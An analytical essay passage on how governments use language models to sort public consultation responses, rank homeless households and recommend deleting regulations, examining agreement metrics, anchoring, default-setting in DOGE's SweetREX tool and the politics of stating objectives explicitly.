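In consultation analysis, officials sort the public's replies to a proposal by the points they make. They have no record to check the results against, whereas someone testing a legal tool can at least look up what a court decided. Some governments now use language models for the sorting and judge the models by how closely their labels match the ones people choose. Whether this is a good test depends on what the replies are for.

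### What the law expects

British courts judge public consultations by four tests, known as the Gunning principles after a 1985 case about schools in the London borough of Brent. A public body must consult while it can still change its mind, explain the proposal well enough for people to respond, give them enough time, and conscientiously take their responses into account before it decides. The Supreme Court endorsed these principles in 2014 in *Moseley v Haringey*, a case about a council that had consulted residents on cutting help with council tax but hadn't mentioned alternatives, such as raising the tax or using its reserves. The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* explains conscientious consideration as genuine engagement with what people said.

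In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act makes agencies invite comments on most new regulations, and courts require them to answer the significant ones. Roughly, a comment is significant if it would, if correct, give the agency a reason to change the rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend an air pollution rule. The majority thought the agency had probably failed to answer one objection, that the rule might not make sense if some of the states it covered dropped out. The dissenters doubted that anyone had raised the point clearly.

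Neither country treats a consultation as a vote. An agency can have reason to rewrite a rule after one letter and still be free to go ahead after receiving 10,000. Respondents are also self-selected. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) warns that the share of responses making a point is not the share of the public that agrees with it, and that a more common point need not matter more to the decision. The department's guidance tells staff to write "a dominant view was" rather than "47% of respondents felt".

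### From letters to themes

The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. According to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, analysing a consultation by hand can cost up to £100,000 and take months. Staff or contractors usually read a sample of responses, list the recurring points, called themes, and then read every response and mark which themes it contains.

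The Incubator, a team of engineers inside government, built a tool called Consult that follows the same method with a language model. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes an early version in an official record, DSIT's *Consult*. The process has five main steps:

1. The model judges whether each answer agrees or disagrees with the proposal.
2. It reads the answers in batches and lists the themes in each batch.
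3. It merges duplicate themes and rewrites them in neutral language. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".
4. Officials review the list and can add, remove, merge, split or reword themes.
5. The model reads each answer again and marks which of the agreed themes it contains.

Officials then see the results in a dashboard, where they can search the original answers by theme.

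The fourth step gives officials considerable influence over what the analysis can find. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how Scottish officials used the tool for a consultation on cosmetic procedures such as injections. The officials split a theme about people with legally protected characteristics into one theme for each characteristic, because they knew which decisions the analysis had to inform. In a consultation on disability benefits, officials kept some uncommon themes they thought especially important. Both choices seem sensible, but they required officials to judge what matters before the counting started.

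The neutral wording also has a drawback, because "freedom of choice" could include both answers that say an advertising ban would restrict freedom of choice and answers that say advertising undermines it. An analyst can separate them by using the agree and disagree labels, but only when an answer clearly takes one side. Some of the Scottish reviewers marked answers as "Other" because they had nowhere to put a negative opinion.

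### How the F1 score works

To evaluate the last step, the Incubator compares the themes that Consult marks with the themes that a human reviewer marks. Suppose Consult gives an answer themes A and B, and the reviewer gives it A, B and C. Both of Consult's themes are on the reviewer's list, so its precision is 1. It found two of the reviewer's three themes, so its recall is 2/3. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

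F1 = 2 × (1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

A quicker way to get the same result is to double the number of shared themes and divide by the combined length of the two lists, which gives 4/5. The Incubator scores each answer and averages the scores, leaving out answers to which neither side gave a theme.

Swapping the two lists does not change the score. If Consult had marked A, B and C and the reviewer only A and B, the result would still be 0.8. F1 therefore measures how closely two sets of labels agree, and somebody has to decide separately which set is right. F1 also weights every theme equally, so missing theme C lowers the score by the same amount whether C is "too expensive" or "the proposal conflicts with an existing law".

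### What the evaluations found

The largest published test used answers to the consultation on *Pathways to Work*, the UK government's 2025 proposals to reform disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to the consultation's 17 questions. In the first round, two reviewers separately checked Consult's labels for 1,000 answers to each question. Their final themes were identical 65% of the time, and their average F1 score against each other was 0.710. In the second round, one reviewer checked each of the remaining 70,738 answers. Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged 73% of the time, and the average F1 score between Consult and the reviewer was 0.816. Reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds on each answer.

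Consult had done slightly worse in Scotland, where Makinson and colleagues found an F1 score of 0.76, with 60% of the labels unchanged and a median of 23 seconds an answer. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for a review of the water industry in England and Wales in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

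| Test of Consult | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, reviewers with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Disability benefits, campaign answers, first round | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Disability benefits, campaign answers, second round | 0.86 | not measured |

In the water and disability tests, Consult's labels were closer to the reviewers' labels than the reviewers' labels were to each other. The Incubator concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process. But in the disability test, all the reviewers edited Consult's labels, which can produce this pattern by itself. For example, if Consult gives an answer labels A and B, and one reviewer adds C while the other removes B, each reviewer differs from Consult by one label and from the other reviewer by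 two.

| Pair | Labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and first reviewer | A, B and A, B, C | 0.80 |
| Consult and second reviewer | A, B and A | 0.67 |
| First reviewer and second reviewer | A, B, C and A | 0.50 |

Consult's output matches each reviewer's edited version more closely than the two edited versions match each other. This would be true even if both reviewers had improved the output, because two people who separately correct the same draft usually produce versions that differ more from each other than from the draft, unless they make the same corrections.

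Reviewers make the same corrections when the draft has obvious mistakes. This may have happened with the campaign answers in the first round, where the reviewers agreed with each other slightly more than with Consult. In the second round, Consult's score almost doubled, to 0.86. The Incubator treats this as an improvement but does not explain what changed. The new score came from a smaller sample with one reviewer for each answer, so the increase may be due as much to the themes or the reviewers as to the tool.

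The headline figures for disability benefits have a similar weakness. The 0.710 and the 0.816 come from different sets of answers, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the two rounds. Clearer themes would make any two readers agree more, so the reviewers might also have scored above 0.710 in the second round.

The government's announcement about the water review makes a plainer error by comparing two different measures of agreement. It reports that Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This favours Consult, which could match either group, while the groups could match only each other. A tool that always copied the first group's labels would score 100% on Consult's measure, despite agreeing with the second group only 55% of the time.

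The evaluators also checked whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes, on the reasonable view that officials care more about which points are common than about exact counts. In the disability consultation, themes moved by half a place on average, and only 4 out of 140 moved more than two places. Makinson and colleagues call the Scottish rankings "near-identical", which somewhat overstates the similarity. In the question they chose as an illustration, Consult's most common theme had 318 mentions and its second had 277. The reviewers' corrections reduced the first to 250 and raised the second to 329, so the two changed places. In two other questions, one theme moved five places.

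### What happens when reviewers see the tool's answer first?

The Department for Transport developed its own Consultation Analysis Tool with the Alan Turing Institute and ran it on Google's Gemini models. The tool reads the answers several times in different orders and merges the lists of themes it finds. When it sorts the answers, it marks a theme only if most of its models detect it. In the department's blind tests, people analysed the answers without seeing the tool's output. In its live tests, they started from that output and changed what they disagreed with.

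| | Blind | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for sorting answers into themes | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The department acknowledges that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, may have affected the live results. Anchoring is also a concern when officials check automated decisions about individuals. But other differences between the blind and live tests could explain the results. The tests mostly used different consultations, and the department improved the tool along the way. In the blind tests, a language model judged whether themes matched, while the live results were based on how many themes officials had changed. Many of the blind-test labels also came from paid online workers, who are likely to make more mistakes than the department's researchers.

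One public call for ideas about transport strategy appears in both tests, which allows a closer comparison. In the blind test of three questions, the tool found 64%, 78% and 82% of the researchers' themes, an average of about 75%. In the live test of 19 questions, it found 84%. The gap is about 9 percentage points, compared with 15 overall. Officials working on two other live consultations, about driving tests and ports, added no main themes to the tool's lists, either because the improved tool had missed nothing or because the officials had stopped looking for gaps.

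The best evidence on sorting comes from two questions for which the department also measured how well researchers agreed with each other. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Each row of the table is based on only 50 answers.

| Question | Two researchers | Tool and researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Transport strategy, blind | 0.77 | 0.60 |
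| Survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine, live | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally well on both questions. The tool did clearly worse than a second researcher on the question where nobody had seen its labels, and clearly better on the one where somebody had. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but two small samples from different surveys are not enough to prove that seeing the labels caused the difference. The online workers' results are more favourable to the tool. In blind tests of eight questions, it agreed with individual workers slightly more than they agreed with one another.

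Reviewers can reasonably accept a label they would not have chosen. They may be unsure, for example, whether a complaint about bus fares is also a point about rural isolation, and so leave the tool's label alone. The live test measures how often people accept the tool's labels, and the blind test measures how often they would have chosen the same ones. A high live score is useful to a department that wants acceptable labels quickly, provided that its reviewers check them. The department could test this by planting some wrong labels and counting how many the reviewers remove.

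Many answers were only a sentence or two long, which makes the 19 seconds that reviewers typically spent on an answer less alarming. Reviewers in the disability test were also evidently reading the answers, since they added themes 19,047 times and removed them 6,498 times. The larger number of additions suggests that Consult more often misses a theme than marks one that is absent, although the reviewers may instead have been generous in assigning themes.

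### Agreement with whom?

Neither team claims to have checked its tool's output against known correct answers. The Incubator notes that "there is nothing saying the reviewer label is 'correct'", and the Department for Transport writes that ground truth is "slippery" in this kind of work because experts can legitimately disagree.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025) counts AI as good quality if people agree with how it assigns responses to themes at least as often as they agree with each other. This is a fair test of whether a tool could replace a second reader. But the test gets easier to pass as the themes get vaguer, because people disagree more about vague themes. A department could meet the standard with a badly written list of themes and a tool that applies it as inconsistently as its staff do.

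The tests also tend to examine each step separately, so a score of 0.75 or 0.8 for applying themes does not measure the whole analysis. Consult's scores measure how well it applies a list that officials have already approved, and people wrote the themes used in the Department for Transport's blind tests of sorting. In real use, the tool's first list may leave out a point, and no later step will count a theme that is not on the list. The Department for Transport cites an experiment by Francis and colleagues in which language models both wrote and applied the themes. The best F1 score against a fully human analysis was 0.45. Newer models would probably do better, and official review should catch some of the gaps.

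### The one response that matters

A theme's frequency shows how many people raised a point, not whether the point is sound. Suppose a city proposes to close a street to traffic and receives 5,000 responses. Hundreds complain about congestion, and one ambulance driver explains that the street is the only route to the hospital that avoids a low bridge. If the tool matched the reviewer's labels on every response except the driver's, which it got completely wrong, its average F1 score would still be 0.9998.

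The Incubator's ranking test would not reveal the error either, because in the disability consultation the test excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question. If 5,000 people answered, 249 of them could make the same point and the test would still exclude it. The Incubator had a good statistical reason for leaving these themes out, since small changes in their frequency can produce large changes in rank. It also argues that uncommon themes have less effect on the overall interpretation. That is true if officials want to know what people mostly said, but a court may ask whether officials noticed a decisive objection.

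The Department for Transport took more care over this. Its tool produces a second list, called "golden insights", of points that only a few people made but that may matter for policy. In the driving test consultation, this list averaged 64 points per question, compared with 16 main themes. Officials kept about 90% of the golden insights in the live tests. But the blind tests did not score rare points separately, so they do not show how many important ones the tool missed.

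Officials who read only a sample are unlikely to find those points themselves. In the department's example, officials read 120 of 5,000 responses to check that no main theme is missing. If 5% of the responses mention a theme, there is a 99.8% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. The chance falls to about 11% if five people mention the theme, and to 2.4% for the lone ambulance driver. The check works well for the common themes it was designed for, but finding rare points depends almost entirely on the tool.

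When a theme is missing from the list, the tool's labels do not always show it. In Scotland, reviewers added the label "Other" to 14% of the answers, often because they had found a relevant point that was not on the list. They used the label 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added it, they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". In some of these cases, the person had in fact given a reason.

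The officials said afterwards that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list, which Consult drew up before its final round of merging. They also felt they should have trusted the tool's first themes more and changed them less. In the disability consultation, reviewers marked only 4.5% of answers as making a point outside the list, which suggests the later process worked better. Officials can search for answers that have no theme, but an answer that makes one familiar point and one new one is harder to find, because the familiar point makes the whole answer look as if the tool has dealt with it.

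### How many people is a campaign?

Counting themes also requires deciding who counts as a separate respondent. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the water review, received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four campaigns. It added campaign answers to the main analysis where the campaign had asked a matching question, and otherwise reported them separately. The commission used automated sorting for short answers, while policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities, which contained the most evidence.

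The Department for Work and Pensions received 47,983 responses and separately analysed the 33,220 that answered campaign groups' own questions. Two other organisations gave their members a template to which they could add comments. The department counted each of these as an individual response, because each person had chosen to send it and had added something. Another department might reasonably have counted the shared text once. If 3,000 people use a template that makes four points, counting each response individually adds as many as 3,000 mentions to each of the four themes.

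Even without campaigns, the published percentages look more exact than they are. The department reports that over half the responses to one question (5,917, or 51.6%) called for keeping the existing rules on who qualifies for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. But it also reports that the question received 12,526 responses, which would make the share 47%. The percentages for that question fit a total of about 11,470. The theme is the most common one using either total, but whether it accounts for over half the responses depends on which ones the department included.

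The number of responses matters. If thousands of disabled people independently describe how they would pay for food or care after losing a benefit, their accounts are evidence about the policy's effects. Ministers also have good political reasons to care how many people object. During the consultation, the government dropped its plan to tighten the rules for the payment, although it had not formally asked for views on that plan. But 3,000 copies of a letter contain no more evidence about the policy's effects than one copy, except for anything people have added.

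The Consultation Institute warns that people can now use AI to produce hundreds of near-identical responses and create a false impression of support. Campaigners could also ask a language model to word each letter differently, which would make the letters harder to group. Such responses would distort a count of themes, but they would matter less to an official who was looking for arguments, because the strength of an argument does not depend on how many people send it.

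### Did people do it better by hand?

Supporters of these tools reply that manual analysis was never very consistent. In an early test that DSIT describes, two policy advisers each labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior colleague decided the correct labels. The advisers chose the same themes as each other only 62% of the time. They also made procedural mistakes, such as skipping part of an answer or putting a label in the wrong place, in 29 of their 1,200 responses. But they matched the senior colleague's labels 70% to 73% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4o, a model that is now old.

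The tools also process every response. When people do the work, the Department for Transport recommends basing the list of themes on 100 to 200 responses, and some departments never analyse all the responses to a very large consultation. A response outside the sample can't add a theme to the list, while the tools give every response some chance of doing so, even if they miss some points.

Officials also bring their own expectations. One of the Scottish reviewers said Consult "takes away the bias", because its first list came from the responses rather than from what officials expected to read. Others said it gave them more time to think about what the responses meant for policy. Tests for bias against particular groups are also fairly reassuring. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who reported none. The Department for Transport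 found no consistent disadvantage by age, gender, disability, education, ethnicity or first language, but its respondents came from a paid online panel, which probably includes few people who struggle to write.

These are good reasons to use the tools, but a department can process a response without considering it. DSIT itself mentions unresolved legal concerns about how departments can use AI while making sure that someone appropriately reads and considers all responses. The Consultation Institute goes further, arguing that if an AI summary omits or misrepresents what people said, conscientious consideration has not taken place. The institute sells training on how to avoid such problems, and its conclusion seems too broad. Ministers have long relied on summaries by officials, which also contain mistakes, and a court would probably ask whether the omission was important.

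A tool can make conscientious consideration easier if officials use it as an index. Someone deciding on the street closure could search for every response that mentions emergency services and read them all in an afternoon, which would be difficult with 5,000 unsorted letters. The risk is greater when officials treat the frequency table as the result of the consultation and read only enough letters to find quotations for it.

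### Sorting comments by sentiment

American agencies have begun to use similar tools. SweetREX, the regulation-review tool, can also sort public comments. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to classify each comment as supporting, opposing or neutral toward a proposed rule. The US Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorize comments and detect their sentiment.

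An agency's duty to answer significant comments has little to do with their sentiment. A hospital might support a new safety rule but point out that the agency has counted the same savings twice. The agency has to address that error, but a sentiment tool would simply classify the comment as positive. Sorting by topic is more useful because it can gather all the comments on the cost estimate for an economist to read.

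Former federal officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules that agencies made with the help of AI. The argument is that agencies must show reasoned decision-making, while nobody can generally explain how current AI systems reach their conclusions. This seems strongest where an agency relies on the tool's conclusion, for example by citing a level of public support that the tool calculated. If the tool only sorted the comments and officials wrote a sound answer to each significant one, a court could inspect the agency's reasons in the usual way. If the agency left a serious objection unanswered, a court might overturn the rule even if the agency could explain exactly how its software had missed the comment.

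### Wider use from 2027

The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* page reports that Consult has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments. Demand exceeded capacity by July 2026, when the government's *Consult* (2026) notice invited teams to join a waiting list. The government plans to offer the tool to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing.

As more departments use the tool, they will have to decide how much checking to keep. DSIT promised in May 2025 that officials would always review the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them. The Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every response but did not yet trust the tool enough. The Department for Transport already treats a formal check of its own tool's sorting as optional and prefers to spend staff time on the list of themes and the final report. This is sensible because a missing theme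 affects the whole analysis, while a wrong label usually affects one response.

Reviewing the list is also the harder job. The Scottish officials found it demanding, said it did not get easier with practice, and worried that they had to get the themes perfect because they could not change them later. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not scale well. The officials found their session with the Incubator's engineers particularly useful and wanted more time with them, which will be harder to arrange when every department has the tool.

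## Do models that take instructions in words still need a stated objective?

A housing office that commissions a risk score has to decide what the score should predict. With a language model, it can skip that step. Staff can describe each household in ordinary prose and tell the model to "balance need and benefit", much as a manager might brief a new caseworker. The manager doesn't specify how much extra benefit makes up for a lesser need, so it isn't obvious why anyone should have to for a model. A model can also consider facts that no form has a box for. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, opposes using AI to write regulations but cites supporters who think it could compare more variables and assumptions than people can.

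### The exchange rate nobody wrote

The office avoids writing any weights, but if it has one place in supported housing and two applicants, the model still has to put one of them first. Suppose household X has an 80% chance of becoming homeless again without the place and a 70% chance with it. For household Y, the figures are 50% and 20%. X has the greater need, but the place would cut Y's risk by 30 percentage points and X's by only 10.

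Staff could now lower Y's benefit a little at a time, asking the model again after each change, until its answer changes. If the model switches to X when Y's benefit falls below 25 points, it is treating a 15-point lead in benefit as equal to a 30-point lead in need. It acts as though a point of benefit were worth two points of need, a rate nobody at the office chose.

This doesn't prove that the model contains such a rate, just as choosing firm C for the emergency loan didn't prove that an official had one. Another pair of households might imply a different rate. But an agency could learn a good deal about a model's trade-offs by testing it on 10,000 invented cases, which a model can answer overnight and no official would work through.

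Part of the rate comes from training, in which developers reward the kinds of answer they want, and part from the prompt, the text that the agency sends to the model. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hosseini and Khanna in which models divided goods differently depending on the wording of the request and the character the researchers asked them to play.

An agency can read its own prompt, but it usually knows little about how the model was trained. In the United States this can be a legal problem, because courts can strike down a regulation if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* that an agency using a commercial model cannot tell whether the model relied on such a factor. Agencies mostly buy AI under rules for ordinary commercial goods,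 which make it hard to demand information that other customers don't get. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to negotiate for details of the training instead. That would help, but a housing office could not learn from a list of training documents how the model weighs need against benefit, and it would learn more from test cases like X and Y.

### Ranking homeless households in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues tested two models on real decisions of this kind. Homelessness services in St. Louis give applicants a questionnaire and add up the answers into a vulnerability score, which is meant to help decide who gets scarce housing first. The researchers had the answers and scores of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. They asked the models to choose between pairs of households for transitional housing, a long-term placement with support. They told the models that providers decide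 by "household need and available resources", but gave them no scoring rules.

Models are unreliable when asked to rank hundreds of households at once, so the researchers built each ranking from pairwise choices:

1. They drew about 40% of all possible pairs at random.
2. For each pair, the model chose the household that should get the housing.
3. A standard method turned these choices into a ranking. It imagines someone wandering from household to household, always moving from a loser to one that beat it, and ranks highest the households where the wanderer spends most time.

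They did this twice with each model and compared the results using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. They also compared each ranking with the two official scores used in St. Louis.

| Group | Llama, two runs | DeepSeek, two runs | Models and official scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.19 to 0.16 |
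| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.07 |

Even in the smallest group, each household took part in about 130 comparisons per run, so such low figures are probably due to instability in the models' own choices rather than chance in which pairs were drawn.

The researchers also estimated how much each questionnaire answer counted towards a household's rank. These implied weights changed between runs. For single adults and for families, living in a car had opposite effects in Llama's first and second rankings. For families and young people, some of the strongest influences were unanswered questions. Individual weights deserve some caution, because probably only a few households gave some of these answers.

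The models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They were small even for 2025, but the researchers used them because the confidential data could not leave their own computers. An agency buying a system in late 2026 would get a far more capable model, and perhaps a far steadier one, since GPT-5 gave the right answer 200 times out of 200 in Posner and Saran's legal test. The instability in St. Louis is therefore weak evidence about current models.

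The models may not be at fault for disagreeing with the official scores. Nobody had told them to follow the city's criteria, and the scores were themselves a poor guide to what caseworkers did. Pokharel and colleagues measured how often a ranking placed a household that received intensive housing help above one that did not. Random ordering would do so 50% of the time. The main official score reached 69% for single adults, 53% for families and 51% for young people. For single adults, Llama's rankings reached 62%, slightly better than the second official score at 60%.

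Some of this is due to chance, because help depends on what housing is free at the time. But an earlier study by three of the same researchers found that caseworkers sometimes favoured a less vulnerable household that would gain more from the help. The city's scores, its caseworkers and the two models thus prioritised households differently, and an instruction to consider need did not specify which order to follow.

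### Nine criteria for deleting a regulation

The makers of SweetREX gave their model much more detailed instructions. The tool came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led. Goodwin and Salem report that it was named after its creator, a third-year economics student. DOGE planned to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and expected to find about 100,000 worth cutting, according to the Washington Post's account of a July 2025 presentation, quoted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*.

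DOGE pitched the tool to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that summer. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of slides and instructions that the department released after a records request, describes the process. For each section of a regulation, the software looks up the statutes that authorise it. A language model then recommends keeping the section or deleting all or part of it. Staff review the recommendations in a spreadsheet, and the software drafts the legal documents for the deletions. Later, the software groups the public's comments and drafts the final rule.

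DOGE gave the model nine grounds for objecting to a regulation. Four concern legal authority, such as lacking a clear basis in the best reading of the statute. Two cover rules that merely repeat a statute or that classify people by race. The remaining three are costs that appear to outweigh public benefits, unjustified harm to innovation or economic development, and undue burdens on small businesses. HUD's document describes these three as matters of "high-level policy", and it does not explain how large a burden must be to count as undue. The only thing on the list that counts in a regulation's favour is the mention of benefits in the ground about costs.

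The spreadsheet also records whether a statute *requires* the section, and treats "no" as a recommendation to delete it. This test is much harder to pass than one of whether a statute *permits* the section. Congress often lets a department decide whether to make a rule, for example on the condition of subsidised homes, and a rule made under such a power is lawful although no statute requires it. A tool that recommends deleting every such rule applies a value judgement about how departments should use their discretion.

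### How a default works as an objective

DOGE told HUD's reviewers that the tool's proposed deletions were "the default case". Reviewers only had to select "agree" to accept a deletion, but they had to write three or four sentences of explanation to reject one. Deleting a section that the tool had proposed keeping required about one sentence.

Suppose the tool recommends deleting 1,000 sections. Reviewers are sure that 300 should stay and 300 should go, and have no firm view on the other 400. If sections are deleted unless a reviewer objects, 700 go. If they are kept unless a reviewer approves the deletion, 300 go. The default alone determines what happens to the 400 undecided sections. A default of deletion ranks deletion above retention wherever the reviewers have not ranked them, as an objective function would have done.

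The extra writing acts as a weight in favour of deletion, because a reviewer who thinks a section is mildly useful may decide that it isn't worth four sentences and a discussion with DOGE's team. It also gives the model's errors unequal effects. If the model wrongly finds that no statute requires a section, the section disappears unless somebody notices and writes a defence. Such errors are a practical concern, since TechSpot covered the Post's findings under the title *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*.

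The tool also had numerical measures. It counted the words it removed, and according to the slides, agencies would easily meet a target of cutting ten rules for each new one. Another slide is titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". HUD redacted its contents under an exemption for internal deliberations, so the public can read the criteria but can't tell how strictly the model had to apply them.

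### The case for SweetREX

DOGE responded to such criticism by saying that agency staff "make all the decisions". The tool did the legal research and wrote the first drafts, lawyers edited the results, and reviewers could exclude a section from the exercise. For deletions that might be controversial, the instructions recommended the ordinary procedure, in which the public can comment first. DOGE also estimated that the tool would save 93% of staff time per section, freeing lawyers for more valuable work.

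FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a former Labor Department official who said DOGE's assumptions about reviewing comments were "wildly incorrect", because even a hurried review often took weeks. That alone would make the saving larger than DOGE claimed. The more serious doubt is whether people can check the work in the few hours left to them. DOGE's presentation claimed that the tool had completed decisions on 1,083 sections at HUD in under two weeks, or more than 100 every working day.

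The better defence is that voters elected a president who had promised to cut regulation, and he is entitled to want officials to start from that position. An official with the same orders and no software would lean the same way, and outsiders would find that bias harder to see than a default in a written guide. This is a fair point about openness, but a president's preference does not settle what a statute allows, and American agencies have to give reasons for repealing a rule beyond the fact that nobody objected.

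Authority was also decisive in a similar case about grants. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) reports that DOGE used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to end. The judge strongly criticised this, but she blocked the cuts because they were unconstitutional and DOGE had no authority to direct them.

### Did anyone use it?

The evidence that SweetREX changed any regulation is thin. DOGE claimed in a presentation that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used the tool to write "100% of deregulations". According to News Sniffer's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations*, three HUD employees told the Post that AI had recently reviewed hundreds, and possibly more than 1,000, lines of regulations. Yet Skerry writes in *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* that the tool was still in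 development in August 2025.

In May 2026 a person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the official register of regulations showed whether HUD had repealed anything on the tool's advice. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI systems does not list the tool. WIRED's *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won’t Say How* reported in July that HUD had withheld further records, partly by citing a privilege that does not exist. Democracy Forward, the legal group that obtained the slides, has sued HUD and three other agencies for records on their use of AI in deregulation.

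The administration's published plans are much smaller than DOGE's. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*, counts 702 rules in the plan for 2026, although one rule may cover many of the sections that DOGE counted.

### What would a more consistent model settle?

Pokharel and colleagues ran another experiment with eight models, most of them larger, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0. They used ten pairs of household profiles that an earlier study had shown to 458 online workers. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of returning to homelessness, all eight were highly consistent. Seven favoured the household with the lower risk, while GPT-3.5 favoured the one with the higher risk about 94% of the time.

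When the models saw details of the households but no predictions, their priorities varied from pair to pair. Adding the predictions moved seven of the eight models towards the side they had taken when they saw only predictions. An office could therefore change who gets housing by adding a risk label to each file, without changing the instructions it gives the model.

Greater consistency would still be worth having. Two families with the same answers would get the same rank, and nobody would lose a home because the office ran the software on Tuesday instead of Monday. But consistency wouldn't determine whether an office should favour high-risk or low-risk households.

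Some opponents quoted in Skerry's memo argue that AI probably cannot balance competing priorities because it has no human experiences or morals to draw on. In the experiment, the models readily produced an order of priority, but the office had not chosen it, which suggests a different worry. St. Louis's official scores have many critics, and Pokharel and colleagues accept that the scores can be biased and inconsistent. They still give the scores some standing because the decision to use them came out of a social and political process.

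An office could state its own priority in the prompt, for example by telling the model to put the household with the higher risk first and to use expected benefit only to break ties. That instruction would be a stated objective, in words instead of numbers. A reliable model could follow it, and staff could check whether the model had. If the prompt said only "balance need and benefit", staff could not check this, because choosing either X or Y could count as a balance.

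## Should trade-offs be stated openly and settled by deliberation?

A housing office that writes its priority into a prompt takes a side in an argument its councillors may have preferred to avoid. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, point out that having to state objectives explicitly may expose trade-offs that policymakers had left implicit. In an article for Brookings, Coyle argues that there is often good reason to leave them implicit, because compromises work "by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". She allows that more openness about aims might eventually be healthy for democracies, but says it would certainly be uncomfortable.

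### Agreement without a theory

Coyle wants to protect agreements that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), calls "incompletely theorized." An agreement is incompletely theorized if the people who accept it have not settled the principles behind it or everything that follows from it. For example, people can all vote for the same law protecting endangered species, some because they think humans have duties to nature, some because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure species may yield a medicine.

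People can also agree on a general phrase while disagreeing about what it requires. American legislators have often managed to create regulatory agencies only by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety". Sunstein notes that this leaves the details to people who took no part in the agreement.

Automation threatens such agreements less than Coyle suggests. People who disagree about what disabled people deserve can still accept a precise legal definition of disability, and a program can apply it without being given their reasons for accepting it. Coyle's emergency loan scheme could also run on agreed criteria, as long as there was enough money for every firm that met them. The difficulty arises when money runs short and the program has to rank the firms. Someone outside the legislature always had to define "feasible", but officials and courts could do so gradually,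 as cases arose.

Sunstein's reasons for valuing silence come mainly from courts. Judges have many cases and little time, and they must keep working together, so they avoid attacking one another's deepest convictions unnecessarily. Sunstein (1995) explains in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when judges disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Writing an objective function pushes people the other way, from cases they might agree on to a formula they might not. Sunstein also accepts that abstract principles have a large and proper place in democratic politics, so his argument supports silence from judges more than from ministries.

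Even an agreement on a number can be incompletely theorized, meaning that people can agree on the number without agreeing on the reasons for it. Stephen Breyer, who sat on the commission that wrote the US federal sentencing guidelines, said it had relied on past practice because it couldn't work out a rational scale of punishments when "there are such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions". The commission still agreed on how many months offenders should serve. Members of a committee might likewise agree, for quite different reasons, that medical urgency should make up a quarter of a score. An algorithm can use that weight without the reasons for it, but the weight has to be exact, so the committee can't compromise by leaving it vague.

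### Who gets to see the trade-off?

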